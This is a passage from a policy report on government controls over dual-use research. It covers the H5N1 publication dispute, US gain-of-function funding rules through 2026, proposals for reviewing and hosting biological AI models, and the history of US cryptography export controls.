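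Osterholm, one of the six, complained in a letter that leaked to the press that officials had chosen speakers who favoured publication. Amy Patterson, who ran the board for NIH, disagreed. Relman said he had too little time to assess new data that no outside scientist had reviewed. NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it had funded the research, managed its reviewers, and funded the work of many of them. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending his funder, though he said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, whose institute within NIH funds research on infectious diseases, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Nobody has shown that pressure changed a vote, but a review body outside the funding agency would have avoided the suspicion.

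The board still attached conditions to Fouchier's paper, asking for scientific clarifications and telling him to leave out any additional information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and transmissible. Osterholm mentions in his letter that Fouchier had described a further, unpublished result at the meeting. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) suggested that this was probably the information the board meant, but Osterholm, who also directs CIDRAP, would not confirm it. He predicted that the board would face the same argument again with the next manuscript.

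### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. On 7 March, three weeks before the board reversed itself, the Dutch health minister had told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export licence. The EU's export regulation covers the technology needed to develop or produce listed items, and highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses were on the list. The Netherlands had no law designed for reviewing dangerous publications. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, recalled that officials saw the export licence as the only tool they had (van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*).

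According to Enemark, no European government had previously required an export permit for a manuscript bound for an international journal. Dutch scientists called it censorship. Fouchier said in April that he would send the paper to *Science* without a permit, for which he could have faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. After a closed meeting in The Hague between officials and an international group of experts, he applied for one under protest. The government granted the permit on 27 April, citing among other things the American board's advice and the US government's decision to follow it.

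Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence. The regulation exempts information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", and the centre claimed both exemptions. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both claims. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose was to prevent the spread of weapons. The court said that the study had gone beyond known methods and that *Science*'s willingness to publish it was a sign of its novelty. By that reasoning, hardly any new result could count as public before it was published, so the public-domain exemption would be of little use to someone submitting a paper.

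Whether the study counted as basic research depended on its purpose. The regulation defines basic research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The court thought that producing an airborne virus was a practical aim, and added that individual researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. Fouchier had defended the study as a way to improve surveillance and prepare vaccines, and the American board had accepted those benefits as reasons to publish, but they also made the work look less basic. NSDD-189 avoids this problem because it protects applied research too.

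In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding any of this. It held that the lower court should not have heard the case, because Erasmus had applied for a licence and received it, and so had suffered no damage. The government saw the outcome as vindication, but van der Bruggen thought the legal basis for such licences was still unclear. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he said the common view was still that researchers had to ask for a licence. Someone who wanted a court to decide would have to sue before applying or after being refused. A researcher could also publish without asking and wait to be prosecuted, but van der Bruggen was not sure that anyone would dare.

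The same interview shows how badly export law fits publication. The licence was required because *Science* is outside the EU. A paper in a Dutch journal might formally have needed no licence, even though readers everywhere could have seen it online within minutes. Conference talks raised a similar problem. Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details while the case was unresolved, but he had already announced his main results to an international audience in Malta.

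### A toxin sequence withheld for a time

Redaction got a fairer test in 2013, when scientists chose it themselves. Researchers at the California Department of Public Health found what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, in a sample from a sick baby. They reported that no available antitoxin worked against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the discovery but, at the authors' request, left out the toxin's genetic sequence, which the editors planned to add once an antitoxin existed (Branswell, in *Scientific American*).

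This was a better plan than the one for H5N1. The authors were withholding only the sequence, which they could remove without spoiling the rest of the paper, and they had named the event after which they would release it. They had also consulted several government agencies, but Korch (2014) stated in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that the agencies had neither recommended withholding the sequence nor set any condition on publication. Relman, who reviewed the decision for the journal, praised it in GBH's *Why scientists held back details on a unique botulinum toxin*.

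The threat was much smaller than it had seemed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years for the California department to send it the bacterium. When CDC scientists tested the toxin, the antitoxin already in the government's emergency stockpile neutralised it, according to GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded*. The secrecy was supposed to end once a new antitoxin was developed, but none was needed.

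By then the sequence was already public. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had released it months earlier in a different journal, when there was apparently no published report that existing antitoxins worked (ScienceBlog), though the agency may have known more than was in print. The California team's decision did not bind other laboratories, and any with access to the bacterium could publish what the team had held back.

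Withholding the sequence did no known harm, and it might have prevented some if the first report had been right. But it also made a false alarm harder to correct. The slow transfer of the bacterium to the CDC probably mattered more than the missing sequence, because the antitoxin tests needed the bacterium itself. Both the delay and the missing sequence left other researchers dependent on the discoverers to check the discoverers' own claim.

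### Reviewing a paper after the work is done

Relman said that nobody wanted to discuss such issues "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". When the H5N1 papers reached the board, both laboratories had finished their experiments, and Fouchier had presented his in Malta a month earlier. Tu reports that scientists outside the two groups already knew about the methods and results. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biologist who wanted such research to stop altogether, called controls on publication "utterly futile". The two teams had reached similar results independently at about the same time, so a third could probably have done so without reading either paper.

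There had been earlier opportunities to consider the risk of misuse. In 2006 an expert panel convened by NIH identified the spread of bird flu between people as a research priority, and NIH then commissioned both projects. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, remembered careful discussion of laboratory safety but said that the possibility of misuse "didn't really surface". Keim thought it should have, because the experiments clearly fell into at least two of the seven categories in the 2004 report. In 2007 the board recommended that institutions and researchers report such risks at the earliest stage of a project, but many scientists resisted the extra procedures and the government did not require them.

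At the proposal stage, NIH could have asked for a safer design, agreed with the researchers on what they would publish, or declined to fund the work. Once the manuscripts existed, the government could only ask for limits on what was published. If it had set up a sharing system while the experiments were under way, it would not have had to design one in a few weeks under worldwide press attention.

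Early review also has limits, because researchers do not know what they will find. Fouchier had served on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, and van der Bruggen believes he took the code into account when he began the project, but his team was still surprised by how well the experiment worked. The Royal Netherlands Academy therefore recommended assessing the risk at the funding stage and again as the work went on. It also recommended a permanent independent committee to advise scientists on political and security questions outside their expertise. The Dutch government left such judgements to its existing offices.

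The American government moved in the same direction on 29 March 2012, while the board was still meeting. Its policy requires agencies to screen the projects they fund for dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning legitimate biology that others could directly misuse to do serious harm. Epstein said the policy would have caught both H5N1 studies at the proposal stage. Keim complained that it did not require the reviewers to be disinterested.

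## Funding conditions and release review applied to biological models

The March 2012 policy on dual-use research let federal agencies attach conditions to their money before an experiment began. Officials have rewritten those conditions several times since:

| Rule | Trigger | Reviewer | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, March 2012 | Work on 15 listed agents and toxins that could have one of seven listed effects | The funding agency | New terms, classification or loss of the grant |
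| Funding pause, October 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals | The funding agency | No new money, and a request to stop current work |
| Framework of 2017 | Work expected to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | A health department committee, on referral from the funder | Refusal of funds, or conditions on them |
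| Policy of May 2024 | A longer list of agents, plus pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The institution, the agency and, for the riskiest work, the department | Suspension or loss of funding |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research on any agent | Heads of funding agencies | Suspension, and up to five years without federal life-science money |
| Policy of July 2026 | Much the same definition, plus some research abroad | The institution, the agency and one independent body | Refusal or loss of funds, and the same five-year limit |

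Under the 2012 policy, an agency that could not reduce a project's risk enough could classify the work, withhold funding, or ask the researchers to redact their papers voluntarily. Voluntary redaction was consistent with NSDD-189. A companion policy in September 2014 required universities to do the first screening and extended the screening to privately funded projects at institutions that received federal life-science funding.

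In October 2014, the White House paused new funding for certain experiments and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to study how to judge them. The pause followed a summer of accidents at federal laboratories, including one in which CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax. The board's 2016 advice helped shape the 2017 framework, which allowed funding to resume.

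The pause and the framework both relied on the funder to recognise its own risky grants. Reason (2025) reports that NIH continued to fund research on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause, and that the department's panel never vetted it. The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. NIH has maintained that the Wuhan experiments fell outside the official definitions. Either the definitions were narrow enough to exclude this work or, as critics argue, NIH failed to refer its own project for review.

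President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff had interpreted the policy, write that the government introduced it and "then quickly rescinded" it. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and allowed 120 days for a replacement policy, which arrived more than ten months late. Funders meanwhile paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on scientists' reactions.

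### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) abandons lists of agents. It prohibits federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research could have "significant negative societal consequences" and seeks or risks one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat.

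The lead researcher first judges whether the project might meet the definition and attests to the answer in writing. If it might, a committee of at least five people at the institution analyses its risks and benefits. The funding agency then sends the file to a single independent review body for the whole government, which has about 90 days to make a recommendation. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers said the definition did not apply.

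An institution that breaks the rules may lose its current grants and its eligibility for new ones. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal analysis, adds that false certifications could expose institutions to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained dishonestly.

In principle, the review body cannot use a project's large benefits to justify approving dangerous research. It can only find that the project, perhaps after changes, falls outside the definition. But under a footnote, reviewers must weigh the value of new medical countermeasures, so benefits can still affect the decision. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told Huxiu (虎嗅网) that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University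 thought it would discourage infectious-disease research generally.

The system is not yet fully working. The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the review body and 17 November for guidance to institutions, although another passage gives agencies 180 days. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed no such guidance on 24 November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until NIH has set its own requirements.

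### Computational work and the review board

The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including "development of computational models and software", unless it involves an "entity of concern". Researchers may use software to design new forms of biological agents, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify such an agent.

The policy covers researchers at government-owned laboratories run by contractors, so national laboratories are not exempt. If the developers of the example model proposed to build a virus it had designed, they would need to put the project through review, but they can train the model and publish its weights without that review.

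The exception for entities of concern covers research in a listed country, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. A foreign student working on a project in the United States does not trigger it, but the project might lose its exemption if the student continued the work during a summer in a listed country.

The case for leaving computational work out is reasonable, because a digital sequence cannot escape from a laboratory and a broad rule would cover a great deal of harmless genomics. But the policy's definition of negative consequences includes an "information hazard", meaning harm that comes from knowledge itself. The argument over the H5N1 papers was about that kind of harm, and a capable model could pose the same hazard.

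The 2024 policy had at least called for voluntary guidance on computational research. The National Academies' *Navigating the Benefits and Risks of Publishing Studies of In Silico Modeling* (2025) describes a workshop that followed from that request. According to the National Academies, about 250 people attended the workshop in April 2025, a month before the executive order. The new policy instead provides for an interagency group to monitor developments in biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on using AI in hazardous projects. In September 2026, two House committee chairs asked DOE, NIH and the National Science Foundation to report gaps in biological security, according to Mondaq's *House Bill Seeks Information On Federal Biotechnology Research And Security*. The chairs cited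 the convergence of biotechnology and AI as one source of risk.

The new policy does not mention NSABB or give it a role. Congress wrote the board into law in December 2022, so the policy could not abolish it, and the board's 2023 advice had contributed to the 2024 policy. It is unclear whether the board still has a working membership. The new review body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, which addresses Paul Keim's complaint about the 2012 policy. However, this body reviews proposals, and the policy assigns nobody to test finished models. For risky manuscripts, it only suggests that journals consider stricter review.

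### The NIH rule that already binds weights

One federal rule does restrict model weights, to protect privacy. NIH keeps many human genomes in controlled-access repositories because a genome can help identify the person it came from. Researchers who want the data sign an agreement not to share it with anyone NIH has not approved. The agreement also covers data derivatives, meaning things made from the data.

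NIH's notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, issued on 28 March 2025, treats generative models and their parameters as data derivatives. Approved users may train a model if NIH has approved that use, but may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep the model after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project.

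NIH worries that a shared model could leak memorised genomes. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH described the restriction as a temporary pause and asked how serious such leaks might be and which techniques could prevent them. It took responses until 16 July 2025.

That December, NIH (2025) proposed a wider policy that would put 11 kinds of human data behind access controls. The draft's requirements set no terms for generative models, but the policy would apply to research "deriving data from human data", which could be read to include training. Comments closed on 18 March 2026. Harvard Medical School listed the draft as still under consideration in late November, so there is no final rule. NIH also does not appear to have issued its promised guidance on sharing models, and the temporary pause has lasted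 about 20 months.

The same draft would remove non-human genomes from NIH's genomic data policy and leave them to its general policy on sharing research data. NIH is tightening its control of human data without adding any for pathogens. Researchers may not publish a generative model trained on the controlled human genomes, but the notice would not stop them from publishing one trained on virus genomes.

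The rule is easy to apply because NIH only has to ask whether a developer trained on the controlled data, and can avoid the difficult question of what the model can do. It also binds everyone who signs the agreement, including companies that use their own money. But the origin of the data is a poor guide to danger, so the rule restricts a harmless model trained on controlled genomes and does not cover a hazardous one trained on public sequences. Deleting a model also prevents anyone from checking published results against it.

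### Sorting pathogen data into tiers

A more ambitious proposal would control data because of what a model might learn from it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts newly created biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", numbered 0 to 4. The paper notes that more than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed data controls of some kind.

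Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and users could obtain this data through managed, logged access. Levels 2 and 3 mostly cover measurements that connect a virus's sequence to its behaviour, in animals at Level 2 and in people at Level 3. Level 4 covers data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains, and users would have to pass screening before seeing it.

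For the top two levels, the proposal relies on trusted research environments. Approved researchers send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before anything leaves. Health researchers already work this way with patient records in England and the United States, though not for training runs on the scale of large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar users from removing the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. Under that rule, a laboratory's choice of data would often determine in advance whether it could publish its model.

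Three experiments support the idea that viral training data matters. The developers of the protein model ESM3 left viral proteins out of its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The genome model Evo 2, trained without viruses that infect complex organisms, did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on the missing kind of data, and it became better at predicting human virus sequences it had not seen and at identifying variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity.

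The last experiment also shows the limits of leaving data out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the resulting ability modest, but concludes that filtering alone is not enough to stop people from adapting a model for harmful purposes. Developers achieve little by leaving data out if anyone can download the same data and add it back. That is the best reason for controlling the data itself, but the experiments used existing sequences, which the proposal would not restrict. They show that virus sequences help a model with virus tasks, not that restricting new data would keep a model weak.

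The higher levels also rest on the assumption that measurements of what viruses do will be especially useful for training, because it is hard to predict from a sequence alone how a virus will behave in a living body. Yet some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If those models improve, the levels will restrict the wrong data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and call for systematic experiments to test the assumption.

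Scientists who favour open data have practical objections too. NIH committees that screen requests for human genomes can take months, and some researchers have complained that the decisions seem arbitrary and are almost impossible to appeal. Secure computing is expensive for small laboratories. Access rules could also revive the grievance that Indonesian officials had over the H5N1 papers, if countries that supplied virus samples had to apply for the resulting data. And if one country restricts data while others publish theirs, the restrictions burden its scientists but add little security.

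To address some of these concerns, the proposal would have Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules, fund a shared secure platform, and guarantee researchers prompt decisions and a route of appeal. The board would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak, but this might come too late for scientists who use routine data to detect outbreaks. The proposal also argues that controls on data could make open models safer to release, because people who downloaded them would find it harder to add the missing knowledge. This ought to appeal to supporters of open models, but it depends on older, public data being a poor substitute for the restricted data.

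### Reviewing the example model before release

No federal rule requires anyone to review the example model for potential misuse. The laboratory could do so voluntarily, or DOE could make a review a condition of the award, with checks when the team chooses its data, before training starts, and before release.

Before choosing its data, the laboratory should read the terms on the controlled collection. If the collection consists of human genomes from NIH, the team may not publish the weights and must delete them when the project closes. Everyone who handles the weights, including the student, must be an approved user. If the collection holds pathogen data from another source, the NIH notice does not apply, and the team must check that source's terms and consider the danger of misuse.

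The laboratory could also estimate how much the controlled data adds by training two small models, one with the data and one without. If each were a tenth of the planned size and trained on a twentieth of the planned tokens, it would need 1/200 of the computing for the full model, or about $1,000 at the prices assumed earlier. If the two did equally well, the laboratory could leave the controlled data out and avoid its restrictions. If the data made a large difference, the laboratory could train one version without it for release and another with it for hosted access. Small models can miss abilities that appear only in larger ones, so the comparison can guide the choice of data, but the finished model would still need testing.

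Before training, the partners should agree who will decide on release, which tests they will run, and what results would lead them to host the model rather than release its weights. The university could then decline, and the student would know whether a thesis could depend on publishing the weights. Even if the university accepted the terms in advance, barring it from publishing the weights would probably conflict with NSDD-189, so DOE would be in a stronger position if the laboratory did the final training and kept the only copy.

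The team could also test partly trained versions of the model. The July 2026 policy requires laboratory scientists to stop work that may have become dangerous gain-of-function research and report it within 24 hours. A similar rule for training would let the partners change the data before paying for the whole run.

### What a board would have to measure

A board that reviewed models would need test results instead of manuscripts, and members able to judge those results. The government's new review body must include experts in fields from microbiology to ethics and cybersecurity, but it is not required to include machine learning experts. It may add other fields, and it would need to add machine learning before it reviewed models.

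The board would first have to establish which biological tasks the model can do, and how it compares with models that anyone can already download. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* separates several achievements that public debate often conflates: predicting what a sequence does, improving it, designing a working protein, generating a whole genome, and producing a living organism with dangerous traits. Researchers have used the Evo models to design 16 viable viruses that infect bacteria, but no published study has shown an AI designing a new human pathogen that was confirmed in the laboratory. The board would learn little about danger by scoring models on the novelty of their sequences, since a novel sequence may do nothing.

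The board would also need to know how much the model helps real people, which depends heavily on the task. The same review describes a randomised study of 153 novices in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory work related to virology. In another study, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on digital tasks as those with only the internet. The board would learn more from testing trained biologists, because they are better able to ask useful questions and recognise bad answers.

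A capable user could build on the published weights, so testers should also assess a version that specialists have trained further on relevant data, and one connected to software agents that can plan and run other tools. The adapted model may be more dangerous than the original, so the testers would have to keep it secure and delete it afterwards. They should also check whether the model repeats controlled training data.

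The board would also have to estimate how much more scientists and health agencies would gain from the weights than from hosted access.

In March 2012 NSABB adopted a test of "significant and near-term" risk, which is poorly suited to model weights. A model that helps nobody today may become more useful to an attacker as laboratory automation and software agents improve, and by then nobody could recall the weights. A board should consider what the weights might add over several years, even though its forecasts will often be wrong. If it can't tell, it could recommend hosting the model instead of releasing the weights, and set a date to review the decision.

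### Hosted access in place of redaction

A board could not remove part of a finished model the way NSABB tried to remove methods from papers. It could recommend publishing the paper, a summary of the tests and a version of the model trained without the sensitive data, while the laboratory hosted the full model. The laboratory could also limit the hosted model's outputs. For some viruses, it might let users score sequences they supply but not generate new ones.

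With hosted access, officials would still have to choose the users, as under the H5N1 plan, but they would not have to send anything secret abroad. A foreign health agency would hold only its own questions and the model's answers, so no one could obtain the model through a freedom-of-information request to that agency.

NIH already allows something similar with human genomes. Researchers often have incomplete genetic data, and an imputation server fills in the gaps by comparing the data with a reference panel built from other people's genomes. On a server run for NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, users upload their data and receive encrypted results, and the server deletes the files after seven days. Users never receive the controlled genomes in the panel. In the December 2025 draft, NIH sought comments on letting approved users operate such servers, provided that NIH or another federal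 agency funded or ran them.

The example model could work in much the same way. But if the team had trained it on NIH's genomes, they should get NIH's permission before opening the service to people who are not approved users. The notice bars sharing the model, and it is unclear whether using it to answer questions counts as sharing.

Hosting the model would not stop a vetted insider such as Bruce Ivins from misusing it. Investigators could use the logs to see what the insider had asked, which they could not learn from a redacted paper's recipient list, but the host could not take back the answers. A user might also collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, so the host would need to limit how many answers each user could get.

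A hosted model would also have drawbacks for honest users. The host could see their research questions, which might trouble a company or a foreign government. Users would lose access if the service's funding ended, whereas a downloaded model would keep working. A slow or arbitrary access committee would draw the same complaints as NIH's. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a guaranteed timetable and an appeal to a neutral body for decisions on data, and both would be just as useful for decisions on models.

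### Models trained without public money or data

Funding conditions bind only those who accept the funding. The July 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent checks, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility later. A company that trains a genome model on public sequences with its own computers has accepted none of these terms. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 chose to leave out viral data, but a competitor could include it.

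The funding conditions also do not bind someone who downloads a published model. The government could stop funding a laboratory that released weights in breach of its award, but doing so would not recover the weights.

The government can also intervene when someone orders the DNA needed to turn a design into a physical molecule. This control is also a condition of funding. By 13 July 2027, NIH-funded laboratories must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. Nextgov reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signatories of a June 2026 open letter asking lawmakers to make screening of online DNA orders mandatory.

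Conditions on data access apply to more companies than conditions on grants, because a company that wants NIH's controlled-access genomic data has to sign an agreement even if it receives no federal funding. DOE could use the same method with partners such as Arcee AI, which is itself arranging the training of Genesis-Science-1. If a later model in that series needed sensitive biological data from the national laboratories, DOE could supply the data on condition that the company kept the weights private until the model passed agreed tests.

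## Export licensing: the cryptography disputes

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Until the 1970s it had few rivals in cryptography, the design of methods for keeping messages secret. Then university researchers, many of them paid by the National Science Foundation (NSF), began publishing methods that the agency might not be able to break. The government tried to influence their grants, imposed secrecy on a few patent applications and asked authors to let the agency read their papers before publication. By the 1990s it relied mainly on requiring export licences, and it dropped most of those requirements in 2000.

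### Grants and patents

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a staff paper for the Corson panel, describes the early disputes. In May 1977 two NSA representatives visited NSF, and a program officer there agreed to send them cryptography proposals for comment. NSF kept the final decision and warned that it would not accept unexplained recommendations against funding.

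In the summer of 1980 NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. They were two of the three inventors of RSA, a method that lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. NSA believed publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it invited both men to discuss NSA funding instead.

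NSF funded both Adleman's and Rivest's projects anyway. Adleman's grant, approved that December, required him to report any result that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the clause. It already sent its cryptography papers to NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and it negotiated different wording before Rivest received his grant in September 1981. Although NSA stopped neither project, it gained its own grant programme under the U.S. Code (1981), which lets its director pay for outside research if the award is "clearly consistent with the national security".

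The NSA knew that it had not made full use of the government's research funding. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of classified NSA lectures, Boak (1981) called this funding a "wedge" that nobody had yet used with much force. In the same passage, quoted in *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide* (ianG, 2015), Boak partly blamed the academic backgrounds of the officials who managed the grants.

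Patent secrecy orders were a blunter method that also reached people without grants. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office forbade him to disclose it to anyone except federal agents, with a penalty of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason, no end date and no indication of how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year. The government had probably helped to pay for Davida's invention. In a comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), a reader identifies a patent that is probably his, and it acknowledges NSF funding.

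### Voluntary review

Researchers also feared prosecution. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter warning that papers at an upcoming symposium might break the law on arms exports. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would back the presenters in court.

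In 1980 the American Council on Education convened a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send manuscripts to NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could refuse to take part or ignore the advice. Davida, the only dissenter, thought a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

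By 1982 NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The 46 were a sizeable share of the field's output, which was fewer than 100 papers a year. But the agency could review only the papers that authors chose to send. It was also unhappy that journals' reviewers saw manuscripts at the same time as it did, because a "blockbuster" paper might get out before anyone could stop it.

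At the NSA's request, Xerox decided in 1989 not to publish a paper on fast encryption by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. But outside reviewers already had copies, and John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, obtained one and posted it online.

No later count of reviewed papers seems to have been published, nor any official reason for the scheme's end. It probably lapsed because authors faced no penalty for ignoring it and because the group had designed it for a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and the field soon outgrew that number. In *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), written during the H5N1 dispute, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin judged that the scheme had failed to stop or even slow research. Wallerstein had already doubted that other fields could copy it, because few had a small community, an expert agency to review papers and so few troublesome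 papers.

### Encryption as a munition

Export controls were compulsory. Until the end of 1996 the State Department listed encryption as a munition under the Arms Export Control Act, along with tanks and body armour. The list covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". The department's Office of Defense Trade Controls issued licences with technical advice from NSA, and exporters could ask the office to rule on whether a product was on the list. The Act barred courts from reviewing a decision to list an item.

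Releasing technical data to foreigners inside the United States could also count as an export. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials had applied this rule to academic research at open scientific meetings. The Commerce Department, which took over most encryption licensing at the end of 1996, defined export separately for encryption software. Under its definition, putting an encryption program on the internet counted as exporting it unless the person took adequate precautions against foreign downloads.

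The Commerce Department exempted most software from export licensing if it was publicly available, came from fundamental research, or was already on sale abroad, but it denied all three exemptions to encryption software. NSDD-189 offered little protection against this because statutes override it.

In practice, the strength of a program mattered as much as its category. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. From 1992 the government quickly approved mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible keys. American customers could buy 128-bit versions, which allow about 3 × 10³⁸. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days on borrowed computers to find the key to one message protected by the 40-bit export version of the Netscape web browser. A government with specialised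 machines could presumably have done it much faster. Some companies sold two versions of a product, and others avoided the expense by selling only the weak one, even to Americans.

### The book and the diskette

The State Department applied these rules differently to printed source code and to the same code on a diskette. In February 1994 Philip Karn, an American engineer, asked the department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier's textbook, which prints the source code of several encryption programs. The department replied that it did not control the book's export. When Karn asked about a diskette holding the same source code, the department told him that the diskette was a munition. His appeals within the department failed, the last in June 1995.

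The government explained that a computer can use a diskette directly, whereas a book only informs its reader. Karn replied that anyone could type the code in or scan it. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declined to review the department's decision because the Act barred judicial review. He also rejected Karn's free-speech claim, holding that the regulation was content-neutral. While Karn was appealing, the President moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and the appeals court sent the case back without ruling on Richey's decision. Commerce then classified the diskette as controlled. James Lewis, a Commerce official, wrote to Karn that the new rules "fully satisfy constitutional requirements" and cited Richey's decision as support.

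Supporters of the encryption program PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") made extensive use of the exemption for books. Phil Zimmermann had released the program free in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before closing the case in January 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the code of a new version in volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages, and about 70 volunteers in Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning them and correcting the errors.

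That took real work, but the volunteers had to do it only once. After they finished, anyone could download the program from a European website. The Commerce Department had anticipated this problem and reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan, but using that power would have meant requiring export licenses for books.

### Bernstein's case

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle partly to show that the export rules made no sense. The rules controlled encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which reduce any input to a short output from which nobody can practicably recover the input. Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around such a function. Its source code was under four printed pages long and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own.

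In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, his encryption program. The department called Snuffle a munition, although it also described the program as "not incorporated into a finished software product", according to the 1997 district court opinion posted by EFF. It told him he needed a licence for the source code, a set of instructions in English, and his academic paper. He sued in February 1995. That June the department said its rules did not restrict the paper after all.

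In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code was speech and that the munitions rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department rules that had replaced them, but suspended her order while the government appealed.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the district court's ruling. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as economists use graphs, and that code does not lose First Amendment protection because a computer can also run it. In their view, the government was therefore requiring scientists to get a licence before publishing. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the judges considered hardly any limit. Officials were supposed to decide applications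 within 90 days, but that deadline no longer applied once they referred one to the President. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

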